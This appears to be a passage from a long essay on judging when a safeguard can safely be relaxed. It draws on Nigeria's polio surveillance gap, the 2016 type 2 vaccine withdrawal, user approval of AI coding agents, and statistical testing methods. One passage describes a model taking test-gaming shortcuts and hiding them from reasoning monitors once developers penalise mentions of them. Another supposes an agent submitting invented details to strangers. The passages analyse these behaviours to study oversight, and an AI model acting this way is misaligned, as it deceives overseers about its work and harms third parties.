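Poliovirus is harder to rule out because most people who catch it never become visibly ill. The most common wild strain, type 1, paralyses about one person in 200 infected. If every case of paralysis reaches the authorities, the chance that $n$ infections produce no recorded case is

$$0.995^n.$$

There is a 37% chance that 200 infections cause no paralysis, and about 600 infections are needed before that chance falls to 5%. For type 2 poliovirus, which paralyses about one infected person in 2,000, about 6,000 are needed.

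Health officials count months without a case, not infections, and vaccination makes those months less informative. If the virus infects 300 people a year, 600 infections take two years. If vaccination cuts that to 100 a year, 600 infections would take six years. But a virus that infects so few people may also die out by chance, so a long period without cases can mean either that the virus is gone or that it is still infecting a few people at a time.

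Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, used computer simulations to estimate how likely it is that poliovirus is still circulating when no cases appear. In a population of 200,000, the chance that silent infections remain after two years without a case can be as high as 38%. It takes more than three years without a case to be 95% certain that the virus has gone. Even after five years, the chance that it is still circulating can be between 0.1% and 1%.

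The commission that certifies polio eradication used this result to set its first criteria. However, as Nightingale and colleagues point out, the calculation assumes that every case of paralysis is reported. If doctors report only half of them, it takes about 1,200 type 1 infections instead of 600 to reach the same confidence.

### Nigeria's two quiet years

In 2015, a year after Nigeria's last known case of wild polio, the World Health Organization took the country off its list of places where the virus was endemic. Officials judged the danger to be lower, but they continued vaccination, the main safeguard.

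Statistical models suggested that wild poliovirus had probably gone from Nigeria. In *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria*, McCarthy, Chabot-Couture and Shuaib (2016) estimated a 91% probability that the virus had gone from Kano, the state with the most recent case. They noted that the other states had gone even longer without one. Another model, which Nightingale and colleagues describe, used data up to March 2015 and gave an 84% probability that the whole country was free of the virus. If the virus was still present, the model gave a probability above 99% that a case would appear by the end of 2015. No case appeared, so by Bayes' theorem, anyone who trusted both figures should have entered 2016 at least 99.8% sure that the virus had gone.

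In the summer of 2016, polio paralysed four children in Borno State, in north-east Nigeria. Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues (2017), in *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas*, report that the closest known relative of these viruses had last been detected in Borno in 2013, so the virus had been spreading there undetected. Insurgents had cut off about half of the state's settlements, and in the areas they held, nobody vaccinated children or looked for cases. Two of the four children had never received any polio vaccine, and the other two had not finished the course.

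The people most exposed to the virus were therefore missing from the record. Officials knew they couldn't reach these areas, but according to *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas*, many of them thought the populations there were too small and scattered to keep the virus going.

The usual checks on surveillance didn't reveal the gap. One is whether doctors find enough paralysis from other causes to show that they are looking. The target was two cases a year per 100,000 children, and most Nigerian districts recorded at least ten times as many. But a high rate in the accessible part of a district can hide a complete lack of reports from the rest.

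Nightingale and colleagues later estimated that Nigeria's surveillance had only a 5% to 9% chance each month of detecting the virus at the low level they considered critical. At 7% a month, a virus still circulating at that level would go undetected for 23 months about 19% of the time. If the odds that the virus was gone started out even, 23 months without a detection would raise the probability to about 84%, close to the 85% from their full model. This is much more cautious than the earlier forecasts, but it still makes the lack of detections fairly good evidence. If the virus is confined to places where nobody looks, the monthly chance of detection is close to zero, and 23 months without a detection are almost no evidence that it is gone.

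*Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* (Wassilak, Mohamed and Bigouette, 2025) describes how Nigeria's polio programme used satellite images to find inhabited compounds and estimate how many children lived there. Soldiers escorted vaccinators into some areas, and residents with mobile phones reported cases of paralysis from inside others. In 2020, after nearly four more years without a case, officials certified Nigeria free of wild polio. The second clean record was longer than the first, but it also covered many of the people the first had left out, which waiting longer would not have done by itself.

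### Withdrawing the type 2 vaccine

In April 2016, a few months before the virus reappeared in Borno, 155 countries and territories withdrew a safeguard against another strain, type 2. They replaced an oral vaccine against types 1, 2 and 3 with one that left out type 2. Health officials were right that the original hazard, wild type 2 virus, had gone. It was last detected in 1999.

Countries had a good reason to stop using the type 2 oral polio vaccine. Oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which occasionally paralyses a vaccinated child. The virus can also spread from child to child where few people are immune, and after enough time it regains the ability to paralyse. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's web page *OPV Cessation* says that type 2 caused over 90% of the cases from these vaccine-derived strains. With the wild type 2 virus gone, the type 2 vaccine seemed to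 be doing more harm than good.

But the vaccine also protected people against the strains it had produced. Withdrawing it would eventually remove the source of those strains, but children born later would be less able to resist any that were already spreading. The same vaccine protected against wild and vaccine-derived type 2, but they were separate hazards, so 17 years without wild type 2 was no evidence about the risk from vaccine-derived type 2.

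Molodecky and Sutter (2024), in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*, judge the withdrawal of the type 2 oral polio vaccine a failure. Vaccine-derived type 2 virus caused 318 recorded cases of paralysis in 15 countries between January 2010 and April 2016. In the eight years after the withdrawal, it caused more than 3,300 cases in 43 countries. Cases rose steeply only after the third year.

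| Year after withdrawal | Cases of paralysis | Countries with cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84 | 7 |
| 4 | 544 | 21 |
| 5 | over 1,000 | 24 |
| 6 | 758 | 20 |
| 7 | 601 | 20 |

The first two years looked promising, with infections in only four countries, and early evaluators called the withdrawal a success. But most young children still had some immunity from the old vaccine. By the fourth year, more than 80% of them were susceptible. The HIV studies could start counting infections almost at once because a preventive drug leaves the body soon after a patient stops taking it. The vaccine's protection lasted longer and accounted for much of the good record in the first two years after officials withdrew it.

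The planners had foreseen the danger from vaccine-derived strains, so they required countries to be free of persistent type 2 outbreaks before the withdrawal. At least three outbreaks were spreading undetected, in Somalia, Syria and the Philippines, although the condition appeared largely met on the available record. The planners thus partly missed this second hazard, as officials in Nigeria had missed the first.

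They also went ahead without some of the planned protection. Countries were supposed to add at least one dose of inactivated vaccine, which contains killed virus and can't start an outbreak, but the programme had secured only about half the doses it needed. Some countries that seemed to be at low risk had to wait, including Angola, which then had 141 cases in less than a year.

Molodecky and Sutter mainly blame the programme's failure to stop outbreaks once they began, not the decision to withdraw the vaccine. The old vaccine left behind about as many outbreaks as planners had expected. Pakistan and Syria quickly stopped their early ones, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not. Health workers fought these outbreaks with a type 2 live vaccine, which started new ones wherever a campaign reached too few children. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has had 26 separate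 vaccine-derived strains since the withdrawal, 22 from vaccine used inside the country.

By then the decision was difficult to reverse. Manufacturers had stopped producing type 2 vaccine in bulk, strict rules on handling the virus made it hard to restart production, and the emergency stockpile was running low. The polio programme needed stronger evidence before it acted than an operator whose robot can be sent back to the detour the same afternoon it falls on the ramp, because the programme could not reverse its decision that quickly.

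The withdrawal did prevent some harm. Before 2016, the old vaccine paralysed an estimated 200 to 400 vaccinated children a year, and type 2 caused only some of those cases. Even if removing type 2 prevented 200 cases a year, that would be 1,600 over eight years. At their earlier rate, vaccine-derived outbreaks would have caused about 400 cases in that time, but after the withdrawal they caused roughly 2,900 more than that. The comparison is rough, because outbreaks might have grown anyway as preventive campaigns became less frequent.

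Vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus spread in Egypt for about two years from 2020, and inspectors found it in sewage across the country. Nobody was paralysed, because more than 95% of children had received their routine vaccines, including the inactivated polio vaccine, which protects against paralysis but does much less to stop the virus from spreading. An official who looked only at hospital records would have concluded that Egypt had no type 2 virus.

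Molodecky and Sutter recommend withdrawing the remaining oral vaccines from low-risk regions first, defining failure in advance, reviewing progress every three months and reaching a final verdict after two years. A phased start would limit the damage from a mistake. Two years seems too early for a verdict, at least one based on case numbers, since the type 2 withdrawal still looked promising at that point. Reviewers would need to measure how many children remain immune and whether the virus is still spreading.

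### AI agents and the people who approve their actions

Users of AI agents relax a safeguard when they stop checking each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default it asks permission for many of these actions, but users can let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. Many of them seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening.

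Approving actions one at a time can produce better evidence than a detour does. A user who reads each request sees what the agent would have done, including anything harmful, and can refuse it. If the user has read 300 requests and found none that were harmful, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of harmful requests in similar work. But if the user clicks "yes" without reading, the approvals don't show whether the requests were harmless. The evidence also applies only to the kind of task the user was supervising. Three hundred harmless edits to a website are weak evidence of what the agent would do with a customer database.

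Anthropic's figures don't show whether the users who stopped approving each action suffered more harm. They may also overstate how much individual users change, because people who had an early accident could have stopped using the agent before reaching 750 sessions.

A user who stops checking may also learn late, or never, about harm to other people. Suppose an agent with web access submits invented details through a stranger's online form. The recipients may not know that an agent sent them, and could need weeks to trace the submission to the user. Until they do, the user's record shows no violation, so the most recent weeks of such a record should count for little.

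Training can also improve a record without improving the agent. Developers can sometimes catch a model taking shortcuts, such as satisfying a test without doing the task, by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 40 out of 100 tasks and mentions 30 of them in its reasoning. The developers then penalise every mention. If the model still takes 40 shortcuts but mentions only 10, the number visible in its reasoning has fallen by two thirds.

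A developer who counted only the visible shortcuts might decide that this model needed less supervision. Correcting the count for missed shortcuts would not help unless the developer knew that the share missing from the record had risen from 25% to 75%.

### How far such cases can be trusted

Real cases can show what is possible. Nigeria's national surveillance system went two years without detecting a virus that was still spreading, and the vaccine withdrawal removed a safeguard and released a hazard other than the one that safeguard was designed for. But these cases don't show how often relaxing a safeguard goes wrong, because nobody keeps a list of all relaxed safeguards.

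The cases that become well known are also unusual. A failure that paralyses thousands of children leads to an official evaluation, while quietly dropping a safety rule without consequences leaves nothing to study. Needless precautions are even less visible. If the Swiss doctors had followed the guidelines, their patients would have gone on taking the drug, and nobody would have counted the side effects as a mistake. With AI, the public mostly learns about incidents that a company has both noticed and chosen to disclose, so a company that reports none may have safer models or may not be looking for incidents.

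How safe the polio vaccine withdrawal looks depends on which countries one examines. The Americas and most of Europe stayed free of vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks, but they had had little trouble with them before. Of the countries that had recorded cases between 2010 and the withdrawal, only India and Myanmar stayed free afterwards, and they had had just three cases between them.

The Spanish drug trial avoids most of these problems. Its investigators chose the patients, the outcome and the rule for restarting treatment before they knew how any patient would fare, and they randomly assigned patients to stop or continue the drug. They would have had to count any case of pneumonia in either group.

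## Tests that can show a hazard has gone

The investigators in the Spanish trial set their rules in advance, then let patients be exposed to the fungus without the drug. The grocery robot's operator can test the ramp in the same way. How long the test should last, and whether the robot should take part at all, depend on how much harm a fall would do.

### How much evidence the stakes require

Suppose caution costs 1 unit at each exposure and a violation costs $H$ units. Relaxing the constraint saves 1 unit per exposure and loses $qH$ on average, so it breaks even at

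$$q = \frac{1}{H}.$$

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that $q$ is below this level takes about $3H$ clean exposures. That is 300 if $H = 100$ and 30,000 if $H = 10{,}000$. The ramp has $H = 100$, since a fall adds 400 minutes and the detour adds four. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a carmaker that would give up the benefits of 100 million faultless miles to avoid one accident. By the same rule, it would need about 300 million clean miles.

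A modest record is enough for the grocery robot, because the harm from a fall is small and reversible. The operator needed to be 95% sure the gutter had been repaired when being wrong meant a whole winter of falls, but much less is at stake if the robot goes back to the detour after its first fall. On a ramp as bad as in the first winter, that fall comes after five trips on average, so the trial saves about 20 minutes and loses 400, a net loss of about 380. If the gutter has been repaired, the short route saves 480 minutes a winter, or 2,400 over five winters. The trial is therefore worth running if the chance of a repair is above $380/2{,}780$, or about 14%.

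This reasoning requires a correct $H$ and a quick way to reverse the decision, which the polio programme lacked. If the robot could slide into someone at the bottom of the ramp, a fall would be far worse than losing 400 minutes.

### A staged relaxation

Before the first trip, the operator writes down which trips count as exposures, how many the test needs, what counts as a violation and what ends the test. The robot then returns to the ramp in stages, and a violation at any stage stops the test.

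Returning robots in stages matters most when operators are slow to learn of violations. If 100 robots return to 100 ramps on the same morning, and every ramp is as bad as the first one was, about 20 robots will fall before anyone reads the logs. Sending one robot first limits the number of falls to one. The operator can also make early falls less harmful by sending the robot out empty with an attendant beside it. But an empty robot may grip differently from a full one, so its trips are weaker evidence about ordinary deliveries.

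The operator also has to know that the trips took place when ice could form and that the sensor works. A wet tile left beside the ramp each evening can check both. If the tile has no ice on it in the morning, that morning's trip doesn't count. If the tile is icy, the attendant rolls the robot's wheel over it, and the log should record a slip if the sensor is working.

Even a well-run test of this kind detects a hazard that is still present by letting it do harm. Suppose $H = 10{,}000$ and the test runs for 30,000 exposures. If $q$ is 1 in 1,000, the chance of finishing without a violation is about one in 11 trillion. On average, the violation comes after 1,000 exposures, so the operator saves 1,000 units and then loses 10,000. The test also rejects many relaxations that would have been worthwhile. If $q$ is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the break-even rate, the test still ends in a violation 26%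 of the time.

### What to require after a failure

A fall on the ramp disproves the claim that the hazard had already gone. The operator may still want to run a second test, either because someone has now mended the gutter or because $q$ might be small enough anyway. The operator would then need to decide how long that test should be.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this question for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The target was 99% confidence that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Starting from a uniform prior, this requires 4,602 demands in a row without a failure. After a failure, engineers would fix the fault and run the same test again. The regulator considered this cautious because the software got no credit for its successes before the failure. But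 this rule also ignores the failure itself, so even bad software would eventually pass after enough repeats.

Littlewood and Wright's first rule uses the whole test history to calculate how many demands in total are needed to meet the target despite the failures. Their second rule instead requires a predicted 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. Both rules initially require 4,602 demands without a failure.

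| Failures so far | Total demands, to bound $q$ | Total demands, to forecast the next 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the first rule, if the software fails on demand 1,000, the repaired version must handle another 5,635 demands without failing. If it fails on the last demand of the first test, the repaired version must handle only 2,033 more, so a late failure makes the second test easier than the first. The second rule never makes the second test easier than the first. After $r$ failures in $n$ demands, the average estimate of $q$ is $(r+1)/(n+2)$, and offsetting each further failure takes roughly another 4,600 demands without a failure.

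Littlewood and Wright prefer the forecast, because a plant's owner wants to know whether the system will work next year. For the ramp, with a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, the test needs about 300 trips if there are no falls. If there is one fall, it needs about 470 trips in total by the first rule and about 600 by the second.

Both rules assume that the repair leaves $q$ unchanged and that testers notice every failure. The first assumption is pessimistic if the repair worked and optimistic if it made things worse. Littlewood and Wright did not solve the latter case.

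### Inspecting the cause

If a violation must not happen even once, the operator needs evidence that doesn't come from violations. Often the easiest way to get it is to check whatever causes the hazard. For example, someone could pour a bucket of water into the gutter on a mild day and see whether it drips on the ramp.

Suppose a leaking gutter drips in 95% of such tests, and a mended one lets a stray drop fall in 2%. A test with no drip then has a likelihood ratio of $0.98/0.05$, or about 20. It raises the belief that the gutter is mended from 10% to 69%, about as much as 300 clean icy trips would if $q$ were 1%.

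Inspection covers only the causes someone thought to check. Meltwater from a snowbank could also freeze on the ramp, and a gutter joint might open only when the metal shrinks in the cold.

### Probing just inside the boundary

An agent can also approach a hazard in small steps, if it can measure something that worsens gradually before harm occurs. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It starts from at least one option known to be safe and tries only options that it can certify from earlier measurements. Let $h$ be the lowest safe value of the measured quantity, $\ell(x)$ a cautious estimate of its value at a point $x$, and $L$ the most it can change per unit of distance. A new point $x'$ is certified if

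$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two points. Within the certified set, SafeOpt tries the most uncertain option among those that might be the best or might enlarge the set.

Suppose the robot measures how well its wheels grip and needs a grip of at least 0.2. Grip can change by at most 0.01 per centimetre and is at least 0.45 at the top of the ramp, so the next 25 centimetres are safe. If the grip at the end of that stretch is at least 0.40, the robot can go another 20. Its steps get shorter as it nears ice, and it stops before it slips. Sui and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the algorithm stays safe with high probability and finds a nearly optimal choice among those it can reach safely. The robot can't cross unsafe ground, so a strip of ice halfway down the ramp would keep it from reaching the dry half below.

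The guarantee depends on the smoothness assumption, which real ice can easily violate. If grip can drop from 0.6 to 0.1 within a centimetre at the edge of a patch, $L$ is 0.5 per centimetre, and the first measurement certifies only half a centimetre.

Software for the method often adds another weakness. It estimates unmeasured values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts each value from nearby ones and gives a margin of error. The theory specifies how wide that margin must be, but programmers usually use a rule of thumb instead, such as two standard deviations. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a test function with this rule of thumb, and 2,862 runs tried something unsafe. With the theoretical margin, no runs did so when the bound on how irregular the function could be was correct, but 1,338 did when the bound was too low.

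Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently cannot reliably derive the irregularity bound from what they know about a machine. The safety of their alternative depends only on $L$ and a limit on measurement error, assumptions that engineers can more often justify, but *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that finding a valid $L$ is not trivial in practice. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the irregularity bound from data and gives a safety proof for the resulting algorithm.

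A robot on slippery ground may also skid away from its intended destination. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends this family of methods to check every place the robot might skid to, as well as its destination. The method was tested in eight simulated landscapes with hazards such as craters and quicksand, where the robot moved as intended only 35% of the time. Robots using an earlier method that ignored skidding entered unsafe ground in 65% of 80 trials, while those using the new method never did. In a harder version with continuous movement, the rates were 49.8% with the earlier method and 6.8% with the new one. The robot had a sensor that measured the danger of the ground directly and was given the probability of each skid in advance, both of which the operator would have to supply.

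### Searching for failures in simulation

An agent can fail repeatedly in a simulator without harming anyone, but random trials are still a slow way to find rare failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand, and the typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes, more than its entire training used.

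A search found the humanoid's falls faster by learning from earlier versions of it. Those versions had fallen much more often, so a neural network could learn from them which starting positions were dangerous. The search drew many random starting positions, tested the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell, which took a median of 33 episodes.

Deliberately searching for failures makes them seem more common than they are. To correct for this, Uesato and colleagues used *importance sampling*, the same kind of reweighting used in off-policy evaluation. If the search picks a position 1,000 times as often as it would normally occur, a fall from there counts as a thousandth of a fall. Their method needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

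Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial driving system for trucks. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 simulations with random errors, which puts the crash rate below 0.15% by the rule of three. One search method, trained to choose harmful errors, then caused crashes in 94.6% of 300 episodes. The errors it chose were far less likely than random ones, so that figure is weak evidence of the crash rate on the road. A second method chose more plausible errors and still caused crashes in 3.1% of 300 episodes.

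Language models have concentrated weaknesses too. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models many versions of the same school arithmetic problems. In one problem, 82% of one model's failures came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within roughly a tenth of its value takes about 10 million random samples. By focusing on inputs that often caused failures, Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to reach the same precision.

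The search can miss a kind of failure that the weaker agents never had. So a search that finds nothing is good evidence only if it would have found a failure if there were one. Testers can check this by planting a fault and seeing whether the search finds it.

A more basic limit is that a simulator cannot show whether a hazard has gone. It has ice on the ramp only if a programmer put it there, so no number of simulated trips can show whether the real gutter leaks. The operator can use the simulator to estimate $q$ on an icy ramp, and a good result would support the claim that falls are rare.

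### Counting near misses

The robot's log could record wheel slips as well as falls. Suppose a wheel slipped on every icy trip in the first winter, and one in five of those trips ended in a fall. If that ratio still holds, a ramp with a 1% chance of a fall has a 5% chance of a slip. Ruling out such a ramp with 95% confidence then takes 59 trips without a slip, instead of 299 without a fall.

The test also does less harm if the operator stops it at the first slip. On a ramp with $q = 0.01$, a test that continues until there is a fall has a 95% chance of causing one within 299 trips. Stopping at the first slip reduces the chance of a fall to 19%, because four slips in five are harmless.

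In the 300 episodes of their second search, Warner and colleagues counted nine crashes and ten near misses, in which the truck came within 1.5 seconds of a collision but avoided it. In the episodes that ended in a crash, the 1.5-second warning came 2.24 seconds before impact on average. A warning based on how hard the truck would have to brake came only 0.23 seconds before impact, so a poorly chosen margin may give almost no notice.

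The calculation for the ramp depends on the ratio of slips to falls, which can change. Rough frost may let a wheel slip and recover many times, while clear ice topples the robot on the first slip. A ratio measured on frost would then make a record without slips look like much stronger evidence that the hazard has gone than it is. Some hazards, such as a step that suddenly gives way, produce no near misses.

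Safeguards can also keep near misses out of the log. Cao and colleagues point out that a conventional safety filter replaces many different unsafe actions with the same safe one. If the log contains only the action the machine carried out, nobody can tell whether the blocked action would have been slightly risky or disastrous. The operator should record what the agent was about to do and how much margin remained, as well as what happened.

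### A test for the ramp

The operator can combine these methods, starting with the one that carries no risk. The table's assumptions are an initial 10% chance that the gutter has been mended and, if it hasn't, a slip on 5% of icy trips and a fall on 1%.

| Stage | What happens | What stops the test | Chance that the gutter is mended, if the ramp passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket | On a mild day, someone pours water into the gutter | Water drips on the ramp | 69% |
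| Supervised trips | The empty robot goes down once on each of 59 freezing mornings, with an attendant | A wheel slips | 98% |
| Normal use | The loaded robot makes 300 icy trips | The robot falls | Over 99% |

A morning counts only if the tile beside the ramp has frozen and the sensor detects a slip on it. The mornings should cover different kinds of frost. If the gutter still leaks, the bucket test misses the leak 5% of the time, and the supervised trips then have a 19% chance of causing a fall, so the chance of a fall during the first two stages is about 1%. Each stage can also detect some leaks that the other misses. For example, a joint that leaks only in the cold could pass the bucket test and still cause a slip in January.

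A very slow drip could go undetected at every stage. If it makes the robot fall on one trip in 1,000, the robot slips on only one trip in 200, and there is about a three in four chance of seeing no slips in 59 mornings. Falls this rare don't matter when the robot is carrying groceries.

The supervised trips are not worth making for groceries either. At ten minutes a morning, they would take about ten hours of the attendant's time, and the short route saves only eight hours a winter. Passing the bucket test alone raises the chance that the gutter has been repaired from 10% to 69%, far above the 14% that justifies a trial. The operator can then go straight to normal use and return to the detour at the first fall. Someone should repeat the bucket test every autumn because the gutter could start leaking again.

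If a sliding robot could injure someone, the operator should keep the attendant, close the pavement below during the supervised trips, and require far more than 300 trips before normal use. Someone could also measure the grip without sending the robot, by dragging a spare wheel down the ramp on a pole. But it would probably then be cheaper to pay a builder to mend the gutter and to check the repair with the bucket.
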